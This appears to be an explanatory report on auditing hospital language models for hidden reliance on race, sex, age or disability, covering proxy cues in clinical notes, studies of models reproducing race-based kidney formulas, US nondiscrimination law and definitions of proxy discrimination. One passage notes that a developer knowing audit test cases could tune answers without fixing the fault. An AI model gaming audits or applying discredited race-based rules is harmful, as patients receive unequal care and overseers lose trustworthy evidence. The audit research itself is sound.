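# Auditing general-purpose language models for hidden use of race, sex, age and disability in clinical care

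## How a language model can use a patient's race, sex, age or disability without being given it as a variable

Auditing a clinical language model for hidden use of race, sex, age or disability means checking whether it treats patients differently because of one of these characteristics, even though nobody entered it as a variable. The nondiscrimination rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, call for hospitals to identify decision tools whose input variables measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability (the "protected attributes"). This is easy to do for a risk calculator, because anyone can read its list of inputs. A general-purpose language model takes in a whole clinical note instead of a list of variables, and the note can reveal a patient's race or disability in many ways, some of which the clinician who wrote it never noticed.

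### What these models are and where hospitals use them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such models in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its processing units. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by having people grade outputs and rewarding the kind they prefer. Programmers don't have to write in a formula for kidney function. If the model can produce one, it does so from what *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* calls word associations, learned from very large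 collections of text.

Clinicians rarely use a language model on its own. Companies add instructions, document search, filters and a user interface. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. A hospital's deployed configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompt, settings, retrieved documents and software it runs. Two hospitals using the same model may have quite different configurations.

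Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, estimated from 2,203 hospitals' survey answers that 77% used generative AI, which produces new text or images, in 2025. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, put the 2024 share at 31.5%, but they counted only tools built into the electronic health record. The 2025 share for those tools was 61%, so their use roughly doubled in a year.

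Physicians report more modest use of AI. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% said they used at least one AI application in their practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice had. The table compares the two surveys for the main clinical tasks.

| Job | What the software produces | Hospitals using it, 2025 | Physicians using it, early 2026 |
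|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | A draft note, often from a recording of the visit | 73% | 28% |
| Decision support | Suggested diagnoses or next steps | 54% | 17% |
| Portal messages | A draft reply to a patient's question | 42% | 19% |
| Discharge paperwork | Summaries or instructions for going home | 34% | 30% |
| Chart summaries | A short version of a long record | 33% | 28% |
| Patient chatbots | Direct answers to patients | 32% | no figure |
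| Prior authorization | A request that an insurer approve treatment in advance | 30% | no figure |

The categories do not match exactly. The hospital figure for chart summaries covers only nursing handoffs, and the one for decision support includes older predictive software as well as language models. A hospital counts as a user if it uses the tool at all, which probably explains much of the gap between 73% and 28% for visit notes. Patients seek triage advice (whether to go to the emergency room, see a doctor or stay home) without any hospital's involvement. Ranji reports in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that 16% of US adults consult a chatbot about their health at least monthly.

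Unequal treatment is easier to notice in some of these jobs than in others. A triage chatbot gives an answer that an auditor can compare across patients. A chart summary contains no decision, but it can still influence one. If the software keeps a line about chest pain for one patient and drops it for another, a doctor who reads only the summaries may treat the two differently without knowing why.

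### A list of inputs and a page of text

Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, the widely used formula of 2000 had four inputs: creatinine, age, sex and race. Anyone reading that formula could see that it used race. A successor from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A committee could delete that multiplier, and this is more or less what happened in 2021, when a consensus statement recommended race-free kidney equations, as Mensah (2026) recounts in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*.

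Nobody can tell which facts a language model uses by inspecting it, because its input is prose and no weight is labeled "race." An outsider can only work out which facts matter by varying them and comparing the answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for heart disease in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for 20 known risk factors, asked three models for each patient's ten-year risk, and fitted an ordinary regression to each model's replies, which in effect produced a list of inputs with a weight for each. The weights differed between models. Waist-to-hip ratio counted for about nine times as much in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates as in GPT-4's, and higher uric acid raised the risk in both of those models but slightly lowered it in Gemini 1.5 Pro. A finding about one model may therefore not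 apply to another. The method can also weigh only the variables that the researchers thought to include.

Language models have learned associations between diseases and the groups of people who get them. In a study reported in Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, researchers had two models write 36,000 short descriptions of patients and compared the invented patients with real ones. OpenAI's o3-mini misrepresented the racial mix for 78% of the conditions and DeepSeek-R1 for 89%, compared with 67% for the older GPT-4. The study shows that the models have associations between race and disease that they could use in clinical care, but it does not establish that these associations alter a diagnosis.

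### Four routes in one note

Take an invented emergency department note:

> Keisha Washington, 58, Black woman, brought in by staff from her group home. Medicaid. Uses a wheelchair. Right flank pain since Tuesday, "hurting real bad," claims it is 10 out of 10. Creatinine 1.3. Asking for something stronger than ibuprofen.

Suppose the hospital's software passes this to a language model and asks how urgent the case is, what to give for pain, and how well the patient's kidneys are working.

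A clinical note may state the patient's age, race and sex outright. This route is the easiest to find and to block, since software can delete the words. Models may also behave best when the attributes are stated. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that developers train models to respond carefully when a protected attribute comes up, so a plain label might prompt caution where a subtler cue would not. They tested this idea on pain cases and found no sign of it, though they could not rule out sizable differences in opioid decisions. The possibility still matters for audit design because most clinical audits so far have used plain labels.

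A name or the wording of a note can imply a patient's race. Deleting "Black woman" from a record still leaves the name "Keisha Washington." Audits outside medicine, in hiring for example, have repeatedly found that models favor some names over others, although Young and Matthews also cite a preregistered study in which none of 36 planned comparisons held up. A patient's own words, such as "hurting real bad," may suggest a dialect, and the dialect may suggest a group. The clinician's wording can also matter. "Claims" expresses the writer's doubt and doesn't describe the patient, so it stands in for race only if clinicians write it more often about some groups than others. If they do, a model that takes such words at face value will pass on the clinicians' doubt.

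**Implied by circumstances.** A group home suggests an intellectual or psychiatric disability, and a wheelchair points to a physical one. Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, is linked with poverty, disability and race. These facts are harder to deal with than a name because a good clinician wants them, for example to plan how a patient will get onto the scanner table and who will give her the tablets at home. Circumstances may well have the stronger influence, too. Young and Matthews describe an emergency triage audit in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not.

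**A model can recall race-based rules from medical texts.** Given a creatinine result, it may estimate kidney function, and its training text includes decades of articles that used a multiplier for Black patients. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, and every chatbot gave some answers containing discredited racial claims. The chatbots gave the kidney formula that includes race whether or not the question mentioned race. They gave the comparable rule for lung capacity only when the question was about a Black patient, and one GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people.

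Han and colleagues later measured the size of the kidney effect. They gave the same three models 20,000 simulated patients described by age, sex, creatinine and race, asked for an estimate of kidney function, and fitted the replies to an equation with the same form as the retired one. The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, almost the same as the old formula's 1.159. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the estimate for a White patient was 50, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would get about 58 from GPT-4, 61 from Claude and 50 from Gemini. A higher number makes the kidneys look healthier than they are, which can delay treatment. All three models are old, and hospitals have calculators for this estimate, but the experiment shows that a model can still apply a rule the profession has dropped. It also shows that the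 effect can range from almost none in one developer's model to more than the old formula's in another's.

The routes also combine. To apply a recalled rule about Black patients to Keisha Washington, the model needs her race, which it could get from the label in the note or, if someone has deleted the label, possibly from her name. Deleting the label therefore does not guarantee that the model won't apply the rule.

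### Presence, dependence and justification

People who argue about bias in these models often run together three questions that need different evidence.

One question is whether a note contains enough information for the model to tell that the patient is Black or disabled. The note above plainly does. If the label is removed, only testing can show whether the model can still tell, and it may be better at guessing than a human reader.

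A model that can infer a patient's race from a name does no harm if the inference doesn't affect its answer. The direct way to check whether the output depends on the attribute is a counterfactual test, which runs the same case twice with only the patient characteristic changed and compares the answers. Models often change their answers even when the prompt is identical, so an auditor has to measure how often this happens, the noise floor, by rerunning identical prompts before interpreting a difference. A difference can also be statistically distinguishable from zero but too small for any doctor to act on, as Gemini's 0.8% was in Han and colleagues' data.

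A model's output can justifiably depend on one of these attributes. Kidney function declines with age, so a model that ignored the "58" would be a worse model. The racial multiplier is unjustified because doctors have examined and rejected the reasoning behind it. The wheelchair justifies planning the scan differently but not taking the pain less seriously, and a single answer might do both. *Proxy reliance* means that a stand-in, such as a name, a postcode or a phrase, changes the output by more than its relevance to the patient's medical condition justifies. Lawyers and computer scientists draw that line in different places, but both need medical knowledge, as well as knowledge of the model, to draw it.

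### Who can run an audit, and what they can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define an AI audit as a structured evaluation meant to identify risks and to assess how well a system meets stated requirements. How much it can find depends on access, and they distinguish four kinds:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, nothing more.
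- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees part of the inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
- **White-box:** the auditor has the weights and the internal activity, and can retrain the model.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor gets documents and data about how the developer built and deployed the system.

Black-box access is enough to test dependence, at least on the cases the auditor tries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum any audit needs, since it yields evidence about the actual system in use and the same test still works after the developer changes the model's design. Casper and colleagues accept its value but think it falls well short, because there are too many possible inputs to cover and a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.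 A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the fault. To test presence, a black-box auditor can ask the model to guess the patient's race, but a refusal or a wrong guess proves little. Looking for the information in the model's internal activity takes white-box access or something close to it, and no level of access can settle whether using that information is justified.

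The developer can see the most, including the model's weights, training data and internal test results, but it usually lacks data on the hospital's patients and their outcomes.

A hospital, by contrast, has the records, the outcomes and the deployed configuration, but often can't inspect the model itself. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer, 61% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic records, and only 29% had developed any themselves. They suspect that most hospital-built AI is a commercial model with adjustments such as custom prompts. A hospital does have white-box access if it runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines, though it usually lacks the training data. Young and Matthews report that hospitals increasingly run models this way for privacy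 and cost.

Outside researchers can study open-weight models as closely as they like. To test other models, they mostly depend on a paid connection, known as an API, to send prompts to the developer's servers. The model's answers can change when the developer updates it, which the researchers don't control, or when a hospital adds its own prompts and retrieved documents, which the researchers' tests don't include.

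Developers sometimes grant more access. OpenAI let METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. The evaluation did not concern medicine, and a hospital that wanted the same access from the maker of its note-writing software would probably have to write it into the contract.

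## What US nondiscrimination rules require, and where language models fall outside them

Federal law makes a hospital responsible for discrimination through its clinical software, even if the developer doesn't let anyone examine the model. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, and almost every US hospital receives some. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 that includes a provision on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210. The provision covers AI, but the duty to look for risky tools applies only to tools that have input variables.

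### The prohibition and the two duties

Paragraph (a) prohibits covered entities (hospitals, clinicians, insurers and other bodies bound by Section 1557) from discriminating through their use of "patient care decision support tools." The term means any tool, automated or not, that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. The HHS Office for Civil Rights confirmed in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule, that this includes tools that act on their own as well as tools that assist a clinician. The provision does not cover software for billing, coding, scheduling or staffing if it is unrelated to clinical decisions.

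Most hospital uses of language models fall under § 92.210. Suggesting diagnoses plainly does, and so does a hospital's own triage chatbot. Coverage is less certain for drafting visit notes or summarizing charts, although a summary that a doctor reads before choosing a treatment does support that choice. The rule does not protect a patient who asks ChatGPT for advice at home, because no covered entity is using the tool. It binds a developer only if the developer is itself subject to Section 1557.

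Paragraph (b) gives covered entities an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that "employ input variables or factors that measure" a protected attribute. Paragraph (c) requires them to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. The prohibition in (a) took effect in July 2024, and the duties in (b) and (c) took effect in May 2025.

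The office did not require any particular method of reducing the risk. A hospital still using the race-adjusted kidney equation, for instance, could switch to the version without race. For a tool that uses age, it might be enough to show that age is clinically relevant.

### What counts as measuring race

In the preamble, the office wrote that Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination as a general principle. But it conceded that there are too many possible indirect measures of race or disability for hospitals to find them all, so paragraph (b) does not require them to identify every tool that uses one. They should only "exercise caution" with tools known to do so.

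A hospital can therefore violate paragraph (a) by using a tool that paragraph (b) did not require it to look for. The exception for indirect measures matters little for a risk calculator with 20 listed inputs, but in a language model nearly everything that indicates a patient's race, sex, age or disability, other than an explicit label, is an indirect measure.

In the invented emergency note about Keisha Washington, (b) applies if the hospital's software copies her age, sex and race from the record into every prompt, because the tool then has inputs that measure them. If "Black woman" appears only because a doctor typed it, (b) probably still applies. A lawyer could argue that the tool's only input is a block of text, which isn't a variable measuring anything, but the rule also covers "factors", and the typed words record her race as directly as a checkbox would.

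The name "Keisha" and the phrase "hurting real bad" are indirect measures at most, so the duty to identify does not cover them. The wheelchair is a harder case because mentioning it comes close to recording a disability directly. A race-based formula that the model learned in training is not an input.

Paragraph (c) has the same gap because it covers only the tools identified under (b). On the narrow reading, a hospital could use a language model throughout its emergency department with no specific duty to test it or reduce its risks, though the hospital would still be liable under (a) if it discriminated.

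The office's examples suggest that it would resist this reading. It repeatedly discussed pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Oximeters don't take race as an input, but they tend to overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin, and the office treated them as tools whose risks hospitals may have to reduce. It would therefore have little reason to exempt a language model just because the model's input is prose.

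The gap is also narrower when a hospital knows or should know that a tool could result in discrimination, because the office then expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer about the tool's variables. The office named medical journals, professional associations and news coverage of reliable studies among the places a hospital might learn of a problem. Omiye and colleagues' article, which found that chatbots repeat discredited racial claims, is the kind of source the office described. Asking the developer is less useful for a language model than for a calculator, because the model's developer would also have to run tests to answer.

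### The letter of January 2025

An open letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), explains how the office meant to judge "reasonable efforts." It might weigh:

- the hospital's size and resources;
- the information available when the hospital used the tool, including any notice of possible discrimination;
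- whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customized it;
- what the developer disclosed about inputs and risks;
- whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools.

The second factor was new, and the other four came from the 2024 preamble. Customization is especially important with language models because a hospital that writes its own prompts and chooses which documents the model retrieves has changed the tool, and will find it harder to blame the developer for its output.

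The letter also suggests that staff could check whether a tool's output varies with its measurements of race, sex, age or another protected attribute. If a vendor won't disclose a new tool's inputs, the hospital's IT staff could design their own tests before the tool goes live. The suggested check is close to a counterfactual test, and it works on a language model as well as on a calculator. But it varies only what the tool "measures." A hospital could follow the suggestion by changing "Black" to "White" in a note, leave the name Keisha Washington in place, and fail to detect that the model's output depends on the name.

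According to the letter, using race is "more suspect" than using age, which more often has a clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation. An auditor can expect a medical explanation in many cases where a model treats 40-year-olds and 80-year-olds differently, but should not expect one for a difference between Black and White patients.

It is unclear how much weight the letter still carries. The office's director at the time, Melanie Fontes Rainer, signed it ten days before the change of administration in January 2025. HHS's June 2026 notice on the Section 1557 rule and its July 2026 announcement on race discrimination do not mention it. The letter never had the force of law, but the regulation it interprets still does. A hospital can use the letter as a guide to what counts as reasonable efforts, but should not assume that the present office would apply it.

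### How courts decide whether a proxy is close enough

In the leading case on proxies under Section 1557, *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020), two women with disabling hearing loss challenged an insurance plan that covered cochlear implants but excluded most other treatment for hearing loss, including hearing aids. The exclusion did not mention disability, but the women argued that it used hearing loss as a proxy for disability.

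The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asked about "fit," meaning whether the people affected by the exclusion matched the protected group closely enough to make discrimination a plausible inference. In a standard example from this line of cases, an employer who refuses to hire people with gray hair is discriminating by age, even though some young people have gray hair.

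Kaiser's exclusion matched disability less closely, at least on the facts in the complaint, because many people with hearing loss are not legally disabled and the plan paid for implants that some disabled people need. The court agreed that the complaint was insufficient but said the women should have a chance to amend it, for instance by adding facts that showed whom the exclusion mostly affected.

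Some cues in a clinical note would satisfy this test better than others. Wheelchair use fits physical disability closely, but Medicaid enrollment fits it loosely because most people on Medicaid are not disabled. The fit between a first name and a race varies by name and could be estimated from census or birth records.

The test is still awkward to apply to language models. Kaiser had written its exclusion down, so the judges could compare the wording with the group. With a language model, a patient would first have to prove by experiment that the name changed the answer at all. The model may also combine a dozen weak cues into a fairly good guess at race, even if no single cue fits race closely. And a close fit persuades a court partly because it suggests that someone chose the criterion to reach the group, but nobody at the hospital chose to have the model respond to a name like "Keisha."

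### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, holding that HHS had exceeded its authority by extending sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists the vacated provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. An audit under 92.210 still has to cover sex, but HHS will not enforce the vacated provisions on gender identity.

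A second change affects race more. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced a final rule, effective immediately, that ends disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another. HHS's Title VI regulations had long covered both disparate impact and disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

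HHS gave two main reasons. It concluded that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, so the old regulations exceeded it. It also argued that the regulations gave hospitals and other recipients an incentive to balance outcomes by race to avoid trouble with regulators.

Defenders of disparate-impact rules reply that discriminatory intent is easy to hide and hard to prove, and that unequal effects are often the only visible sign of it. In a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, the Supreme Court reasoned that disparate-impact claims can expose disguised or unconscious prejudice, but warned that liability for a statistical gap alone would push organizations toward quotas.

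Language models strengthen the defenders' argument. A model has no intent that a court could recognize, and the hospital using it may not know that it responds to race. But HHS's concern also applies, because a hospital could try to fix a gap by instructing the model to favor one group.

The July rule changes less for private lawsuits than for HHS's own investigations. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001, individuals have not been able to sue under Title VI over disparate impact alone. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities "along with other evidence" when deciding whether discrimination was intentional.

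Section 1557 prohibits discrimination on the grounds listed in four older laws, and the 2024 rule relies on the regulations under those laws. Removing disparate impact from the Title VI regulations therefore probably removes it for race under Section 1557 too. Sex, age and disability remain subject to their own rules.

| Attribute | Law that Section 1557 borrows from | Do HHS regulations still reach unintended effects? |
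|---|---|---|
| Race, color, national origin | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | No, since July 2026 |
| Disability | Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act | Yes, though appeals courts disagree on whether individuals can sue over effects alone |
| Age | Age Discrimination Act | Yes, with exceptions for reasonable uses of age |
| Sex | Title IX of the Education Amendments | Unsettled outside a few specific provisions |

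Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing all disparate-impact rules. A hospital is therefore unlikely to face a federal investigation merely because its triage software serves disabled patients worse, although the regulation that would support such an investigation still exists.

The shift makes tests that change only a patient's race more important to an audit than average differences between groups. Since July, a hospital's model no longer violates HHS's race rules merely by giving Black patients lower triage priority on average. But if changing only the word "White" to "Black" lowers a case's priority, the model is treating patients differently by race, which is much closer to what the law still forbids.

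### The end of the federal "model card"

When the Office for Civil Rights wrote 92.210, it relied on another rule, HTI-1, to provide information about tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that sets certification standards for electronic health record software, published HTI-1 in January 2024. Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use such software.

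HTI-1 required certified software that supplied a predictive tool to give users a set of facts about the tool, commonly called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 items, including the tool's funder, training data, performance and known risks. The card also had to disclose whether the tool used particular demographic data or data on patients' social circumstances, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Language models probably counted as predictive tools if the certified software's developer supplied them and clinicians used them for decisions, as Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* explains.

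ONC has now repealed the requirement. Its December 2025 proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5), would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but it still eliminated the model card and developers' duty to manage their predictive tools' risks, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. HHS published the rule on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The old requirements formally remain in place until then.

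Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, and that the cards were useful to them before a tool reached clinicians.

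The two HHS offices have relied on each other's rules. In 2024 the Office for Civil Rights expected hospitals to learn from ONC's disclosures which tools used race. In 2026 ONC dropped the disclosures, partly because the nondiscrimination rule was there to protect patients. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool uses race must now ask for that information in its contract. Many decision tools inside electronic records also don't go through FDA review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard for them.

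Without a card, a hospital loses some useful information about a language model. A card could have described the groups on which the developer tested the model, but it could not have listed the names and phrases that change the model's answers.

### Does an audit expose a hospital or protect it?

A hospital that tests its model for racial differences may end up with a written record of one, which some lawyers would rather it did not have. Their argument has become somewhat stronger since July 2026. HHS looks for intent and will weigh disparities with other evidence, and a report that the hospital read and ignored would be damaging. In disability cases, many courts award damages when an organization knew that it was probably violating someone's rights and failed to act.

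During the rulemaking, one commenter asked for a safe harbor for hospitals that use tools within their intended purpose. The HHS Office for Civil Rights did not grant one, answering that each covered entity must comply regardless of any liability the developer may have. Section 92.210 also gives no special protection to internal audits.

Ignorance is a poor defense, however, because the office's standard includes what a hospital *should* know, and many studies of bias in language models have been published. Having a process for evaluating tools is one factor in a hospital's favor. The duty in (b) is also ongoing, so a hospital that avoids looking risks violating it if the tool's inputs do measure race or disability.

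Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of finding an audit produces. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing a neutral policy will hurt one group more is not the same as intending it to. That protects a hospital that finds unequal outcomes across its patients and has a medical reason to keep using the model. It protects the hospital much less if the word "Black" alone changes the model's answer, because such a tool is hardly neutral. It is unclear whether a court would attribute the model's behavior to the hospital, and from what moment.

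Auditing seems less risky than ignoring what the audit finds. A hospital that tests the model, finds a problem and changes the prompt or withdraws the tool has good evidence that it made reasonable efforts. As a remedy, removing the model's reliance on race fits HHS's current position, but adding a racial adjustment to even out the totals is open to the complaint HHS made about the old rules.

### State and European law

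Texas gives hospitals some of the protection that HHS withheld. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. It also offers a defense to an organization that discovers a violation through its own testing, but only against claims under the Texas act, not federal claims.

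Some states now go further than the federal government. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate-impact liability under its civil rights law, which covers hospitals, and apply that liability to automated decision tools. Since January 2025, California has required health plans that use AI to review whether treatment is necessary to avoid discriminating "directly or indirectly" and to have a licensed clinician make any decision to deny care on medical grounds. A hospital group operating in several states may therefore have to consider unequal effects by race even though HHS no longer does.

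A 2000 European Union directive prohibits indirect racial discrimination in health care. A neutral practice that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a necessary and appropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. No EU directive gives the same protection for age or disability outside employment, so patients depend on national law for it.

The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage systems and many AI medical devices as high-risk, and will require their developers to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. An amending law delays the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for triage systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for medical devices. Because testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, the act also lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under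 strict safeguards, if other data would not be enough.

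## What counts as using a proxy: definitions from law and computer science

Section 92.210 does not define "proxy", and the lawyers and computer scientists who have proposed definitions disagree. The choice of definition matters to a hospital because the same model can pass an audit under one and fail under another.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest triage levels, and the phrase "frequent visitor" appears in nurses' notes for 30% of Black patients and 10% of White patients. Whatever the patient's race, the model assigns a lower level, which means a longer wait, in 45% of cases with the phrase and 20% of cases without it. If the groups are otherwise alike, Black patients get the lower level 27.5% of the time (0.30 × 45% + 0.70 × 20%) and White patients 22.5% (0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 20%). The 5-point gap is the phrase's 25-point effect multiplied by the 20-point difference in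 how often nurses write it. Yet if an auditor changes "Black" to "White" in any of these notes, the model's answer stays the same.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the definitions then in use and found that they combine a few basic ingredients: the suspected proxy carries information about the protected attribute, the model uses the proxy, the model does not use the attribute itself, and the results differ between groups. Some authors also require one of these facts to explain another, for instance that the model uses the proxy *because* it carries information about race. Tschantz concluded that no combination is clearly the right one, and that the term "proxy discrimination" fits better as more of the ingredients are present. In the triage example, the phrase "frequent visitor" carries some information about race and the model's use of it produces the gap, but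 nothing so far shows why the model responds to the phrase.

### Legal scholars' definitions

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argued that a model can discriminate without anyone intending it, because facts relevant to a decision may also reveal which group a person belongs to. Most later legal writing starts from this argument. It applies widely in clinical care, since many useful facts about a patient are at least loosely correlated with race, sex, age or disability. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) conceded that there is no obvious point at which a correlation becomes worrisome, or at which a fact is relevant enough to justify using it anyway.

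Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, proposed a narrower definition, under which a neutral practice that hurts one group more is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because* it hurts that group more. They imagine a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have the variants in the family, so the insurer is discriminating by genetic information. Black customers also pay more on average. But membership would probably predict claims just as well after the insurer accounted for race, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination by race.

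Their definition suggests a test for the triage model. An auditor would check whether "frequent visitor" predicts that a case turned out to be less urgent, among Black patients and among White patients separately. If it does, the phrase is useful for a reason other than race, and the 5-point gap is disparate impact only. If it predicts urgency only when the groups are pooled, it is useful only because it reveals race. Past triage decisions would be a poor measure of urgency, because if nurses used to give Black patients lower priority, anything that reveals race will "predict" those decisions.

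European lawyers have a stricter definition for the clearest cases. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a form of direct discrimination in which the decision rests on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The EU's Court of Justice treated pregnancy this way in the *Dekker* case of 1990. A clinical model that penalized pregnancy would probably meet this definition for sex. The phrase "frequent visitor" would not meet it for race, because nurses write it about patients of both races.

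### Association plus influence

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, turned the idea into something a computer can check. They treat a model as a program and search inside it for an intermediate calculation that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the final answer. They measure the association as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

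Here Z is the protected attribute and X is the result of the intermediate calculation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty left about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The score d is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other.

The measure covers both how well X predicts race and how well race predicts X. With enough inputs, an analyst can usually predict anyone's race from all of them together, so using only the first direction would flag almost every model. Requiring race to predict X as well narrows the search to the part of the information that tracks race.

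For influence, they split the program into the suspect calculation p₁ and the remainder p₂, and compute

ι = Pr[p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′))]

where x and x′ are two people drawn at random. In words, ι is the probability that a person's final answer would change if the program used somebody else's result for the suspect calculation. The program has "proxy use" if d and ι both reach thresholds that the auditor sets. Human experts then decide whether that use is acceptable.

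In the triage example, if the hospital sees equal numbers of Black and White patients, d for "frequent visitor" is only 0.03. Two random patients differ in whether they have the phrase 32% of the time. If the phrase changes a quarter of the decisions, ι is 0.32 × 0.25, or 0.08. An auditor who set the association threshold at 0.05 would therefore pass this model, even though the phrase produces the entire 5-point gap. Datta and colleagues also acknowledge that many weak proxies could together have a large influence, which their search can miss.

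A high score can also be misleading. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is associated with race and strongly influences any sensible prediction of sickle cell anemia. Calling the test a proxy for race would be odd, because it is far more closely connected with the disease than with race. Datta and colleagues use their mathematics only to identify possible proxies, and leave experts to judge cases like this one.

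They also proved a result that is awkward for anyone testing a model from outside. A reasonable definition of proxy use ought to meet four conditions:

- using the attribute openly counts;
- replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it still counts;
- adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference;
- a model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute is in the clear.

No definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can meet all four requirements, because a proxy's effect can cancel out before the program produces its output. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses zip codes to pick out White neighborhoods but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan, so its offers no longer correlate with race. An auditor has to look inside the program to find the proxy.

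### Causal definitions

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. A model shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

R is the model's output and P is the proxy. The expression do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by hand rather than selecting cases where it already has that value. Notes that contain "frequent visitor" may also mention more chronic illness, so comparing them with other notes would mix the effect of the phrase with the effect of the illness. Adding the phrase to a note, or deleting it, separates the two effects. For the triage model, the two sides of the equation are 45% and 20%, so the equation clearly does not hold.

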